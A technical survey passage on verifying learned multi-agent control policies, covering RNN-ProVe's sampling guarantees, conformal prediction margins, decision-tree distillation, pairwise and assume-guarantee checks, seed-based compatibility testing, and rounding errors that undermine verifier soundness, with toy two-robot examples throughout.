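Exact analysis needed more than nine minutes to check the tenth step of a single recurrent lunar lander, and a certificate for all time may be impossible to find. When networks are too large for these methods, an analyst can give up some certainty by sampling what the policies do and putting a statistical margin around the result, or by replacing the networks with simpler models and verifying those. Both approaches give percentages that look like verification results, so it is important to know what each one measures.

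### Memories that a robot can never have

To check whether a recurrent policy might choose a bad action in some situation, an analyst has to know which hidden states, or memories, it could have there. Many hidden states can never arise, because no sequence of observations leads to them.

Suppose each of the two robots on the line remembers the previous gap, and the memory can hold any number from 0 to 10. The robots follow their original rule with unreliable wheels, so when they are far apart they close the gap by 1.8 to 2.2 per step. If they are now 3 apart, the previous gap must have been between 4.8 and 5.2, which is 4% of the memory's range. Suppose also that the policy drives too far whenever the remembered gap is smaller than the present one. This flaw is harmless because the gap never grows, but an analyst who tested random memory values at a gap of 3 would see it in 30% of the tests.

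Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, present a method called RNN-ProVe that tries to exclude such memories. They prove that computing the exact share of hidden states that lead to a bad action is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. RNN-ProVe therefore estimates it:

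1. During training, record each state of the environment together with the agent's hidden state at that moment.
2. Train a classifier, a second network, to predict whether a given hidden state can occur in a given environment state.
3. Choose an environment state to check, draw many random hidden states, and keep those that the classifier accepts as feasible.
4. Run the policy on each of these, and report the share that leads to a forbidden action.

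### How many samples are enough

Let p be the true share of bad cases and p̂ the share found in N independent samples. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the two differ by ε or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable failure probability δ gives the sample size:

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.02 and a failure probability of 0.0005, the required number of samples is ln(4000) / 0.0008, or about 10,368. This number does not depend on the size of the network, but halving the error quadruples it.

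RNN-ProVe's total margin also includes the classifier's error rate on examples held back from its training, and an allowance for measuring that rate on a limited number of examples. In Marzari and Marchesini's worked example, sampling contributes 0.02, the classifier's error rate 0.01 and the allowance 0.02, giving a total margin of 0.05 with a failure probability of 0.001.

The formula needs many samples when failures are rare. Estimating a share to within 0.001 at the same δ takes about 4.1 million samples. If no failure turns up, the reasoning behind the 3/N bound applies, and about 7,600 samples are enough to show that the share is at most 0.001.

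### Violation rates in grids and box pushing

Marzari and Marchesini tested two tasks, with ten independently trained policies for each. All the policies are recurrent and were trained with deep Q-learning. In the first task, a single agent crosses a grid with obstacles on about a fifth of the cells and sees only the adjacent cells. A violation is an action that leads to a collision. In the second, two agents must push a large box together, and each sees only the cell in front of it. A violation is any action other than pushing when an agent stands in front of the box.

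The table shows the results with one million random hidden states. The margins hold with 99% confidence, according to the paper's theorem.

| Task | Hidden units | Exact method | Sampling without the classifier | RNN-ProVe | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-by-4 grid | 4 | 1.44% | 23.87% | 1.42% | 1.0 |
| 8-by-8 grid | 8 | 13.01% | 21.24% | 13.37% | 1.05 |
| 16-by-16 grid | 12 | none within 45 minutes | 4.94% | 0.79% | 2.61 |
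| Box pushing, 10 by 10 | 16 | not run | not run | 1.18% | 1.76 |
| Box pushing, 20 by 20 | 32 | not run | not run | 1.73% | 2.12 |

In the smallest grid, sampling without the classifier overstated the violation rate by a factor of about 17. Once the classifier was trained, RNN-ProVe took less than 0.05 seconds per task, while the exact method took about 4 minutes for the smallest grid and 18 minutes for the next.

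In the last three rows, the margin is larger than the estimate, so these results can show that the violation rate is at most a few percent, but not its actual value. In the 16-by-16 grid, 1.64 points of the margin come from the classifier's error rate, so more sampling would not remove them.

### What RNN-ProVe's guarantee covers

The theorem and the table use different ratios. The ratio in the theorem is the volume of feasible hidden states that cause violations divided by the volume of all hidden states, feasible or not. The method instead divides the number of violations by the number of hidden states that the classifier accepted. If a remembered gap between 5.1 and 5.2 causes a violation by the robot above, such gaps make up 25% of its feasible memories but only 1% of all memories.

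The difference is just as large in the experiments. In the 8-by-8 grid, the classifier accepted about 11% of the random hidden states, so a violation rate of 13.4% among accepted states corresponds to only about 1.5% of all hidden states. The stated margin of 1.05 percentage points is far too small to cover this difference. The reported 13.4% is the more useful figure, but the theorem as written does not apply to it. Hoeffding's inequality does support a narrower claim about the violation rate among accepted states.

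It is less certain whether those states are feasible. Marzari and Marchesini measured the classifier's error on part of its own data set, but verification applies it to random hidden states. Suppose only one random hidden state in 1,000 is feasible, and the classifier accepts every feasible state but also 1% of the infeasible ones. Out of 100,000 random states, it would accept 100 feasible and 999 infeasible ones, so about 91% of the accepted states would be infeasible.

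This is a realistic concern because the tasks have a finite number of observations and actions, so a run of limited length can produce only a finite number of hidden states. These are isolated points that a random draw will almost never hit. At best, the accepted states are close to feasible ones. The records also come from training, while the network was still changing, and a later version may store the same history as different numbers. For a frozen policy, recording new runs of that policy would be safer.

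The best evidence for the classifier comes from the smallest grid, where Marzari and Marchesini could determine exactly which hidden states were feasible. When they used this information instead of the classifier, the exact method's result changed only from 1.43% to 1.44%. In the 8-by-8 grid, the exact method and RNN-ProVe relied on the same classifier, so the agreement between the two methods supports the sampling but not the classifier.

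Even a correct rate describes single decisions, not whole runs. A rate of 13% does not mean that 13% of runs end in a collision. Every accepted hidden state counts equally toward the rate, however rarely it occurs, and the agent may seldom enter that environment state. But small rates in many states can add up over a long run.

For a team, RNN-ProVe reports the violation rate of the worst single agent. If two agents each violate their requirement in 1.7% of cases, at least one of them could do so in as many as 3.4%. The method can also miss failures that no single agent causes. For example, when two robots meet at a doorway, either one can go safely, but not both at once. A joint check would have to sample pairs of hidden states that can occur together, because the robots' memories come from the same run.

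### Margins from recorded runs

Conformal prediction puts a margin around a whole run instead of a single decision. It needs a program that predicts where the agents will go, and a set of K recorded runs that played no part in building it. The calibration step turns past prediction errors into a margin:

1. Give each recorded run a score, such as the largest distance between predicted and actual positions at any time in the run.
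2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Let α be the acceptable failure probability. Multiply K + 1 by 1 − α, round up, and take the score at that rank as the radius q.
4. In a new run, draw a region of radius q around every predicted position.

The new run stays inside these regions with probability at least 1 − α. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) explains that the proof requires only exchangeability, meaning that the recorded runs and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 scores. The networks can be any kind or size.

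For example, suppose the two robots start 4.8 apart and each has a 0.1 probability of overrunning by 10% at each step. A predictor that ignores overruns gives a final gap of 0.8. With 99 recorded runs and α = 0.1, the radius is the 90th smallest error, which would usually be 0.1. The region then covers gaps from 0.7 to 0.9, and about 95% of runs end in it.

But the robots can also end 0.4 apart, which is a collision. The region omits this gap and includes 0.9, which they can never reach. A conformal region is therefore neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) also notes that such a set need not be close to the full reachable set. If the region contains no unsafe states, the probability of failure is at most α, but failure may still be possible. Lowering α to 0.0001 would take at least 9,999 recorded runs.

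The guaranteed probability is also an average over all the sets of runs that the analyst might have recorded. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, point out that in practice there is usually only one such set, so they use a guarantee with two probabilities, one for the new run and one for the recorded set. For example, with 99 runs and a 90% target, at least 95% of possible sets give coverage of about 85% or more.

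Scoring whole runs avoids the need for a separate margin at each time step. Geng and colleagues note that with separate margins, limiting the failure probability of a T-step run to α requires a failure probability of α/T at each step. For 50 steps and an overall probability of 95%, each step needs 99.9%, which takes at least 999 runs and makes the regions very wide.

### Reachable sets for several vehicles

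*Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (Muthali, Shen and colleagues, 2023) combines conformal prediction with reachability analysis for a vehicle planning its route among others. A neural network predicts how the other vehicles will steer and accelerate, and conformal prediction turns each prediction into a range. Reachability analysis then computes all the positions a vehicle could reach by steering and accelerating within that range.

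The program keeps calibrating the ranges while the vehicles drive, widening them after each miss and narrowing them slightly otherwise. This keeps the long-run share of misses close to the target even if behaviour changes, but the misses may cluster in the most difficult moments.

To limit the probability of missing any of N vehicles to γ, Muthali and colleagues set the limit for each one to

α = 1 − (1 − γ)^(1/N)

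For three vehicles and γ = 0.05, this is 1.70%. The proof assumes that the vehicles behave independently, given what has happened so far. That is doubtful for predictions three seconds ahead, since drivers can react to each other in that time. Dividing γ by N would give 1.67% without assuming independence, so the assumption gains almost nothing.

On 100 scenes of recorded driving, the computed sets contained all three nearest vehicles between 96.2% and 98.5% of the time, depending on how far ahead the prediction extended, against a target of 95%. The average set grew from 39 square metres after half a second to 3,713 after three seconds, about half a football pitch. In a planning test on 200 other scenes, the vehicle had no collisions. But the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, so they could not react to it, and none of them used a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

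### When agents react to one another

Reactions between agents cause no difficulty if every policy is frozen and the analyst only observes, because the recorded runs already include those reactions. The calibration is no longer valid if someone later changes an agent, because the other agents then behave differently too.

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect. In one test, three agents with neural-network policies had to cover three landmarks without colliding. The researchers made one agent choose the action "down" more often and left the other two policies unchanged. Across their experiments, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell by up to 20%.

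Their own method gives more weight to recorded runs that are more likely under the changed agent's new policy. For each step of a run, it divides the new probability of the agent's action by the old one, then multiplies these ratios to get the run's weight. In the landmark task, this method met the 95% coverage target until the agent's probability of choosing the extra "down" action rose above 0.2. Coverage then fell below the target, though by much less than without the weights.

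Such weights can become extreme. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 12 recorded actions, the run's weight is 2¹², or 4,096. For up to 6.6% of the test cases, the method could give only an unlimited region, which is correct but useless. The weights also require the old policy to choose actions at random, with some chance of choosing every action the new policy might take. A frozen policy that always takes its highest-scoring action does not meet this condition.

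Calibration can itself change how the agents behave. Binny and Dixit study an agent that uses the computed radius as a safety distance. It starts to keep further away from the others, the others respond, and the recorded runs no longer describe how the group behaves. Binny and Dixit therefore record new runs, recalibrate and repeat. They prove that the safety distance converges if a change in it always leads to a smaller change in the next one. If the changes grow instead, the distance may never settle. In simulations with two and three agents, the success rate was up to 9.6% higher than with other conformal methods.

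Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, note that this kind of convergence does not guarantee coverage after each update, so they add an allowance for the agents' reaction. If a new safety margin can raise a run's score by at most M, then q + M is a valid limit after the change. The analyst has to derive M from a model of how the agents react, and M is large when they react strongly.

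Cherenson and Panagou also do not assume that agents behave independently. They calculate one score per mission for each type of robot, so the robots in a mission can influence each other in any way, as long as the missions are independent. For example, if one of five robots is allowed to exceed its error limit, the mission's score is the second-largest of the five errors.

### Copying networks into decision trees

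Distillation trains a simple model to copy a complicated one. The simple model is often a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* proposed using trees to make single-agent policies verifiable, and *MAVIPER* extended tree extraction to policies from multi-agent training.

Decision-tree policies can be hard to verify. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues prove in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* that no algorithm can decide whether every such policy is safe, however simple the system's laws of motion, and that deciding safety within a time limit is PSPACE-complete. Verification is easier when the agents move on a finite grid.

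*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) uses such a grid, with 20 by 20 cells. Teams of three, five or seven drones have 200 steps to capture three targets. Each drone can send one of 128 messages to drones within 8 cells. The policies are neural networks trained with a recurrent version of MAPPO, a widely used multi-agent reinforcement learning method.

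The researchers trained one tree per drone on 100,000 examples of what its network did. On separate examples, the trees chose the same action as the networks in 98.2% of cases for three drones, 97.9% for five and 96.8% for seven. This high agreement depended on specially designed inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received. With only the raw observations, the trees for five drones matched the networks in 78.2% of cases.

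They then translated the trees into a Markov chain for the program PRISM. To keep the chain small, they modelled two drones at a time, represented the others by statistics from 1,000 runs, and added up the collision probabilities of all pairs. Checking five drones took 52 minutes. The trees met 16 of the 18 requirements, including all five on safety. The researchers also simulated the original networks in 10,000 runs, and the table compares some of the results.

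| Property, five drones | Requirement | Trees, calculated | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Minimum distance kept throughout | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| At least one target captured | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All targets captured | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The simulation's rate of 48.2% is hard to reconcile with the 73.8% task success rate that the paper reports elsewhere for the networks. If success means capturing all the targets, the two rates should be about the same.

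### Whether a proof about the trees covers the networks

A tree can copy a policy almost perfectly and still differ on the one decision that causes a collision. For example, the two robots might start between 4 and 5 apart, with wheels that move them without error and 200 steps per run. A simple tree might move each robot 1 toward the other if the gap is at least 2.5 and keep it still otherwise. After the first step, the gap is between 2 and 3. If it is below 2.5, the robots stop. Otherwise, they move once more and stop between 0.5 and 1 apart, so they never collide in either case.

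The original policies move at every gap from 2 to 3, so half of the starting gaps lead to a collision. Yet the trees disagree with the policies on only one decision in 400, in the second step of those runs, which makes the trees 99.75% faithful. A proof that the trees are safe would be correct, but robots running the original policies would still collide in half of their runs.

Farooq and Iqbal give a general bound. If a tree disagrees with its network in a share ε of decisions and a run has H steps, the network's failure probability is at most the tree's plus H × ε. For the two robots, this is 0 + 200 × 0.0025 = 0.5, which equals the true collision probability, so the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. For the drones, H × ε is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. Because no probability exceeds 1, the bound gives no information here, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. Reducing H × ε to 0.007,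 the difference between the trees' 0.3% and the limit of 1%, would require trees that match their networks in 99.9965% of decisions.

The evidence about the networks therefore comes from the simulation and would be just as strong without the trees. Farooq and Iqbal report that only 7% of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two cells, and suggest that this explains why the safety results carried over so well. But the trees are more accurate at this range than they are overall only if more than 7% of all decisions are made with another drone that close.

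Even for the trees, the calculated probabilities are estimates. Their sum over all pairs is a valid upper bound only if each pair's probability is correct, and each probability depends on the statistics that represent the other drones. Farooq and Iqbal put the resulting error at up to 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points for the 21 pairs among seven drones. They write that the total would still be well below the 1% limit, but an error of 1.68 points would exceed that limit by itself.

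They do not claim that their probabilities are safe upper limits, and they propose replacing the estimated probabilities with ranges. They estimate that this would raise the collision figure for five drones from 0.3% to about 0.8%. The ranges could give an upper limit for the trees, but they would not change the difference between the trees and the networks.

The trees do show which questions lead to a dangerous action. Farooq and Iqbal also suggest using them to check other starting positions, such as drones that start close together, without distilling the networks again. But they measured how faithful the trees are on runs from random starting positions. The trees may be less faithful when the drones start close together, because each drone then has more neighbours and more messages to respond to. Of the disagreements they analysed, 68% occurred when a drone had at least three others within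 communication range.

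## What happens when there are more agents, or different ones?

Adding agents increases the computation a proof requires, and changing an agent can invalidate the proof. Most methods for reducing the computation check agents in smaller groups or one at a time, and each relies on an assumption about the agents left out.

### Joint states and binary variables

If each agent can be in 100 local states, two agents can be in 10,000 joint states, and ten can be in 10²⁰. A program that examined a billion joint states per second would need more than 3,000 years to examine all 10²⁰. Frozen policies often reach only a small part of this space, as the job shop agents did, but that part can also grow exponentially with the number of agents.

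In an exact encoding, the number of binary variables is at most the number of agents times the ReLU units per agent times the number of steps. Over ten steps, ten agents with 64 units each need up to 6,400 binary variables, compared with 640 for one agent. The number of cases grows faster, from 2⁶⁴⁰ to 2⁶⁴⁰⁰ in the worst case.

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this worst case. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) studied whether any permitted input to a ReLU network leads to an output in a given set. They repaired flaws in earlier proofs that this problem is NP-complete, and showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It is a special case of reachability for a closed loop that runs for one step.

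The hardness arises because ReLU units can compute logical operations. For example, ReLU(0.1 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.9) equals 0.1 if x is 0 or 1 and is smaller for every value in between. Requiring an output of 0.1 therefore forces a continuous input x between 0 and 1 to be either 0 (false) or 1 (true). For three such inputs, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) equals 1 if at least one of them is true, and 0 otherwise. Networks that combine these units can encode logic problems known to be NP-hard.

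Sälzer and Lange's proof also shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit. Once it is settled which units are active, only a linear program remains, and solving it takes polynomial time. Each additional agent adds more units, so their number has no fixed limit as the team grows.

### Pairs, and the deadlock they miss

A collision always involves two agents, so an analyst can check every pair instead of the whole team. ReBAR-MA took about four hours to check all 45 pairs in a team of ten. This works for collisions if each check allows for everything the other agents might do. Checking two agents as if they were alone could miss a collision, because a third agent might make one of them swerve into the other.

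With more agents, the total collision probability can exceed a safety limit even if each pair is safe by itself. Farooq and Iqbal added up the collision probabilities of all pairs among three drones and got 0.12%, close to the 0.10% they calculated for all three together. But they estimate that for ten drones, with a probability of about 0.03% per pair, the total would be 1.35%, above their limit of 1%. They suggest checking groups of nearby drones jointly to reduce the number of terms in the sum.

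A deadlock can require more than two agents. Suppose three corridors meet at a junction, with a robot waiting in each, and every robot gives way to the one on its right. Robot A waits for B, B waits for C, and C waits for A, so none of them moves. If any one robot is missing, the robot that would have waited for it goes first and the other follows. Every pair therefore passes a check for deadlocks, even though the full team deadlocks. Checking larger groups does not solve the problem in general. At a junction of four corridors with the same rule, any three robots get through, but all four together deadlock.

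The analyst could instead let the third robot do anything while checking a pair. This would be sound, but the third robot could then stand still forever, so the robot that gives way to it would never move. The check would therefore reject the rule even in a building where at most two robots ever meet at a junction.

### Teams of identical agents

If all agents use the same policy and the requirement treats them alike, the analyst only has to record how many agents are in each state, much as the logics with roles count how many agents choose each action. For ten agents with 100 local states each, this reduces 10²⁰ joint states to about 4.3 × 10¹³ and would cut the program's running time from 3,000 years to about 12 hours.

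The method fails if the agents differ in a way that affects their behaviour, such as having different goals or receiving their own identification numbers as input. Giving every agent the same network does not reduce the number of binary variables in an exact encoding, because each copy receives different observations and may have different active units.

Designers can use the same idea before the policies exist. *Compressing Correct-by-Design Synthesis for Stochastic Homogeneous Multi-Agent Systems with Counting LTL* (2026) searches for policies shared by all agents or by groups of agents, which reduces the number of separate calculations. It constructs controllers that meet a requirement rather than analysing policies that are already trained.

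### Checking one agent at a time

Computation grows only in proportion to the number of agents if each agent has its own check. Marzari and Marchesini use separate checks, and define a team as free of violations if every agent meets its own requirement. The checks can then run in parallel, but the definition is adequate only if the individual requirements together guarantee what the team needs, which they do not for the two robots at the doorway.

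A carefully chosen promise can solve this problem. Suppose each of the two robots on the line promises to advance by at most (g − 1)/2 when the gap g is at least 1, and not to advance when it is smaller. If both keep the promise, the gap shrinks by at most g − 1 and never falls below 1. An analyst can therefore prove that the pair is safe forever by checking each network separately over a single decision. The repaired rule passes this check, but the original rule fails because it advances by 1 at a gap of 2, where the promise allows only 0.5.

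This is an example of assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each agent may rely on its neighbours' promises and must keep its own. The first section's step-wise requirement, that a robot never use up more than the whole distance g − 1, was not enough because both robots could claim the same space. The promise here prevents this by dividing the space between them.

Guarantees about progress need more care because they can be circular. If each robot is guaranteed to move once the other has moved, both guarantees hold even if neither robot ever moves. Farooq and Iqbal use statistics about each drone's neighbours instead of formal guarantees, and they acknowledge that the method may miss effects that travel across more than two links between drones.

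### Seven cars and 37 modes

*Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python framework for analysing multi-agent systems. The user gives each agent a few modes, such as "cruise" or "change to the left lane", and writes the conditions for switching between them. A separate function determines how the agent moves within a mode. Verse computes boxes that contain the reachable states and follows only the combinations of modes that arise, rather than listing every combination in advance.

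In the largest test, seven cars drove in parallel lanes. Verse explored 37 combinations of modes and finished in 90 seconds on a laptop. The cars used a conventional steering formula, not a learned policy.

In other tests, a neural network only keeps each drone on its track, while handwritten rules decide when to change tracks. Verse treats the network and the drone's motion as a black box. It runs simulations to estimate how far apart nearby runs can drift, and its guarantee depends on this estimate. The largest drone test had three drones and took 12 seconds.

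In Verse, the motion function receives only the agent's own state, so agents affect each other only when a sensor reading triggers a change of mode. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Verse cannot express a controller that continuously adjusts an agent's motion to its neighbour's position. This excludes the usual form of a multi-agent reinforcement learning policy, which reacts to the other agents at every step, as u(g) does.

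An agent could in principle recompute its action by changing mode at every step. Li and colleagues tried a similar construction on a single system with a handwritten controller. The final computed set was 87 times as large as with the controller kept inside the motion function, and the calculation took 16 times as long.

Accuracy also falls as the number of agents grows. In another test, vehicles in a line brake one after another and must stay at least 1 metre apart. The smallest true gap is between 11.5 and 12.9 metres. The table compares Verse with JuliaReach, a more precise tool.

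| Vehicles | Mode combinations Verse visited | Gap proved by Verse | Gap proved by JuliaReach | Verse, seconds | JuliaReach, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 9 | 11.13 m | 11.88 m | 1.8 | 78 |
| 3 | 7 of 27 | 7.70 m | 11.90 m | 6.2 | 243 |
| 4 | 11 of 81 | 4.26 m | 11.97 m | 21.5 | 447 |

Verse is 21 to 42 times as fast, but each extra vehicle reduces the gap it can prove by about 3.4 metres. Its boxes don't capture how the vehicles' positions are related, so the uncertainty accumulates along the line. If this continued, the provable gap for five vehicles would be about 0.8 metres, too small to show that they keep 1 metre apart.

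### Drones that check each other in flight

Agents can also share the work of checking while they operate. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, tested this outdoors with eight drones. Every half second, each drone computes a box around the positions it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcasts it by radio. If its box overlaps one it receives, the drone brakes and hovers until a ground station signals it to continue.

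The method calculates the box from the drone's measured position and velocity, assuming that the velocity stays roughly the same. It does not analyse the controller, so the drones can run any policy, but the box does not cover everything the policy might do. For a hovering drone, with the stated error margins of 1.5 metres and 1.5 metres per second, the box for the next four seconds extends 7.5 metres in each direction. If the policy suddenly accelerated the drone at 2 m/s², it would travel 16 metres in that time. Later boxes would take the new speed into account, but the first one would be too small.

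In the tests, an operator ordered the drones to fly to the same point. The drones detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before impact. By the 3/N rule, the failure rate could still be about 2%, even if the attempts were independent.

Radio communication was the weak point. A complete check took 500 to 520 milliseconds on average, including about 300 to 500 for broadcasting, and only about 60% of expected messages arrived. Phillips and colleagues calculate that at least one of five messages gets through with 99% probability, since 1 − 0.4⁵ is about 0.99. This assumes losses are independent, but interference could block several messages in a row.

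They also calculate that each drone's computer could handle a swarm of 3,968 drones. The same formula gives only about 630 when it uses the longest computing times from their second round of flights. Both numbers are well above what they expect the radio network to support.

### After one agent changes

A proof about a closed loop holds only for the exact policies in it. Suppose an operator verifies a pair of robots on the line, one original and one repaired. From any starting gap of at least 1, the smallest gap they can reach is exactly 0.5, so they never collide. If the operator then replaces the repaired robot with a second original, the pair can collide, even though the first robot has not changed. Retraining a robot also produces a different policy, even if the average return stays the same, so the proof no longer applies.

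How much work the operator has to repeat after replacing an agent depends on the method. If the proof covers the whole team, the operator has to redo all of it. ReBAR-MA's checks allow the other agents to be anywhere in the region under analysis, so replacing one of ten agents affects only the nine pairs that include it. The other 36 results remain valid if the new agent also stays in that region. In Farooq and Iqbal's method, the statistics about neighbours come from runs with the old agent, so the operator may have to recalculate every pair. With promises, the operator has to check only the new agent.

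### Testing against published agents

The operator may not be able to repeat the proof if other companies own some of the agents. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026), who are not the developers of Verse, argue in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* that verification after the fact does not suit this situation because it requires a mathematical model of every agent and of how they interact. Companies keep their designs secret and update them after release, and some partners may not exist yet. The researchers also object that exact methods scale poorly and that errors in set-based methods build up over time. The objection about errors does not apply to invariants, because checking one step covers all later steps.

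Under one proposal, a regulator would publish a few reference agents, called the seed, and each developer would test its own agent against them. The aim is to approve agents as safe to share an environment without testing them together.

Passing a test with the seed is not enough. Suppose cars drive in a line at 20 metres per second, 20 metres apart, and each driver or computer takes 0.4 seconds to react. A car that brakes at b m/s² travels 8 metres before it reacts and another 200/b metres while braking. To avoid a collision, this total must not exceed the 20-metre gap plus the braking distance of the car ahead.

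| Car behind | Distance it needs | Available behind the seed car | Available behind the hard-braking car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle, 4 m/s² | 58 m | 60 m | 53.3 m |
| Seed, 5 m/s² | 48 m | 60 m | 53.3 m |
| Hard-braking, 6 m/s² | 41.3 m | 60 m | 53.3 m |

The gentle car and the hard-braking car are each safe with the seed car, whichever is in front, and with a copy of themselves. But if the gentle car follows the hard-braking one, it needs almost 5 metres more space than it has.

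Li and colleagues therefore use a stricter standard. They call a set of designs compatible if every group formed from it behaves acceptably, whatever the group's size and even if it contains several copies of the same design. A design is future-proof if it can join any compatible set that contains the seed without making that set incompatible. All future-proof designs are compatible with each other because they can be added to the seed one at a time, and each addition leaves a compatible set that still contains the seed, so the next design can join it.

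In the braking example, a seed with only the middle car excludes both others. A future-proof car must brake no harder than 5 m/s². It must also stop within 48 metres or the distance available behind the hardest-braking car that could exist, whichever is longer. For example, if no possible car brakes harder than 6 m/s², the stopping limit is 53.3 metres. Adding the hard-braking car to the seed raises the braking limit to 6 m/s², so more designs become future-proof. It also rules out the gentle car, which is no longer safe with every member of the seed.

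The definition includes groups of every size, so it covers three-agent deadlocks, but a practical test does so only if it includes suitable groups and starting positions. Li and colleagues also let the set of outcomes in their theory include everything that could happen under bounded disturbances. A reachability analysis could compute that set if the models were available.

### How much can a seed test decide?

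Li and colleagues tested their theory on simulated warehouse robots that follow handwritten rules rather than trained policies. The rules differ only in which of eight nearby cells make a robot give way. Of the 256 possible rules, 38 worked when every robot followed the same rule. But robots that yield to the left inevitably collide with robots that yield to the right, and the largest compatible set contained only five rules.

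The choice of seed had a large effect. When the seed was one of the five rules, no other rule was future-proof. Adding a second rule from the set to the seed made no further rules future-proof, but adding a different one instead made all five future-proof.

The test must also give a developer enough information to recognise a future-proof agent. In the braking example, the measured gaps are sufficient. The warehouse test records only whether a collision or a timeout occurred, so all rules that work with the seed produce the same result. If some of these rules are incompatible with each other, no sound test based on this result can approve any of the rules that work with the seed. Recording the robots' full paths could help distinguish the rules.

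"Future" also has a limited meaning here, because the theory assumes a fixed collection of possible designs. If someone invents a design outside that collection, an agent that was future-proof may no longer be, and the regulator may have to extend the seed. Working out exactly which agents are future-proof is generally intractable, and Li and colleagues leave practical tests to future work.

### What individual standards rule out

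Promises and seed tests both check each agent separately, so they can reject combinations that would be safe. The original robot fails the requirement to cover at most half the distance, even when it is paired with a repaired or parked robot and never causes a collision. A verifier given both policies would accept these pairs.

Li and colleagues make a similar objection to behavioural contracts, which are promises that designers fix in advance. One such contract, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, sets minimum distances between vehicles based on worst-case assumptions about how they move. Li and colleagues argue that contracts commit every agent to a particular way of resolving conflicts, which may be too restrictive for later designs. Contracts are also hard to apply to agents already in use, such as human drivers.

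Their own proposal delays the choice of convention but does not avoid the restriction. A fleet of only gentle cars would be safe, and so would a fleet of only hard-braking cars, but neither design is approved under the seed with the middle car. In the warehouse, a regulator could approve at most five of the 38 rules that work with copies of themselves. An operator who controls all the robots and knows their policies can avoid these restrictions by verifying the exact team, but must check again whenever a policy changes.

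## What does a verdict establish, and what can be done after a failed check?

A verifier can return "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown". A "safe" verdict is about a model, and it applies to the real agents only as far as the model fits them. An "unsafe" verdict should come with a run that developers can test. An "unknown" verdict may mean only that the computed sets were too wide.

### How a "safe" verdict can fail in practice

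The repaired robots, which each advance by (g − 1)/2 up to a maximum of 1, stay safe forever from any gap of at least 1. The same is true if their sensor readings of the gap are up to 0.5 too high, because the gap then never falls below 0.5. Both results depend on the modelled motion, sensor readings, initial states and unsafe set. The table shows three ways the real robots could still fail.

| Assumption | How it can fail | What happens |
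|---|---|---|
| Sensors overstate the gap by at most 0.5 | Both sensors overstate it by 0.6 | At a gap of 2, each robot advances 0.8, which leaves a gap of 0.4 |
| Robots act on the current gap | Readings arrive by radio one step late | The robots go from a gap of 3 to a gap of 1, then act on the old reading of 3 and drive into each other |
| Only gaps below 0.5 are failures | Each robot carries a pallet that sticks out 0.6 in front | The pallets hit each other at a gap of 1.2, before the robots stop |

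An analyst can allow for the first two problems by widening the error range or storing the previous reading in the joint state. The third is harder because no calculation can reveal a failure that nobody included in the unsafe set.

Rounding is a less obvious problem. Verifiers are usually designed to prove properties of a network computed in exact arithmetic, but a robot's computer rounds its results, and the outcome can depend on the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. Working from left to right in a common number format can give 0, because the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next.

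Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for a network computed in exact arithmetic but unsound for the same network as deployed. They also built classifiers that misled every verifier they tested by detecting the order or precision of the arithmetic and changing their behaviour accordingly. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) had already found inputs for which a complete verifier's guarantee was false.

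Without such tampering, rounding matters most when a proof leaves little margin. An original robot paired with a repaired one can reach a gap of exactly 0.5, so even a tiny rounding error could turn a safe run into a collision. Two repaired robots stop 1 apart, which leaves more margin. Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores a set number of digits after the point, can help because its rounding error has a known limit that an analyst can include in the model.

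### What "unsafe" and "unknown" mean

Developers can check an "unsafe" verdict by replaying the counterexample in a detailed simulator or, with care, on the robots themselves. If the replay ends in a collision, the failure is real. If it ends safely, either the model is wrong or the solver's numerical tolerance produced the failure. A wrong model would also cast doubt on every "safe" verdict based on it.

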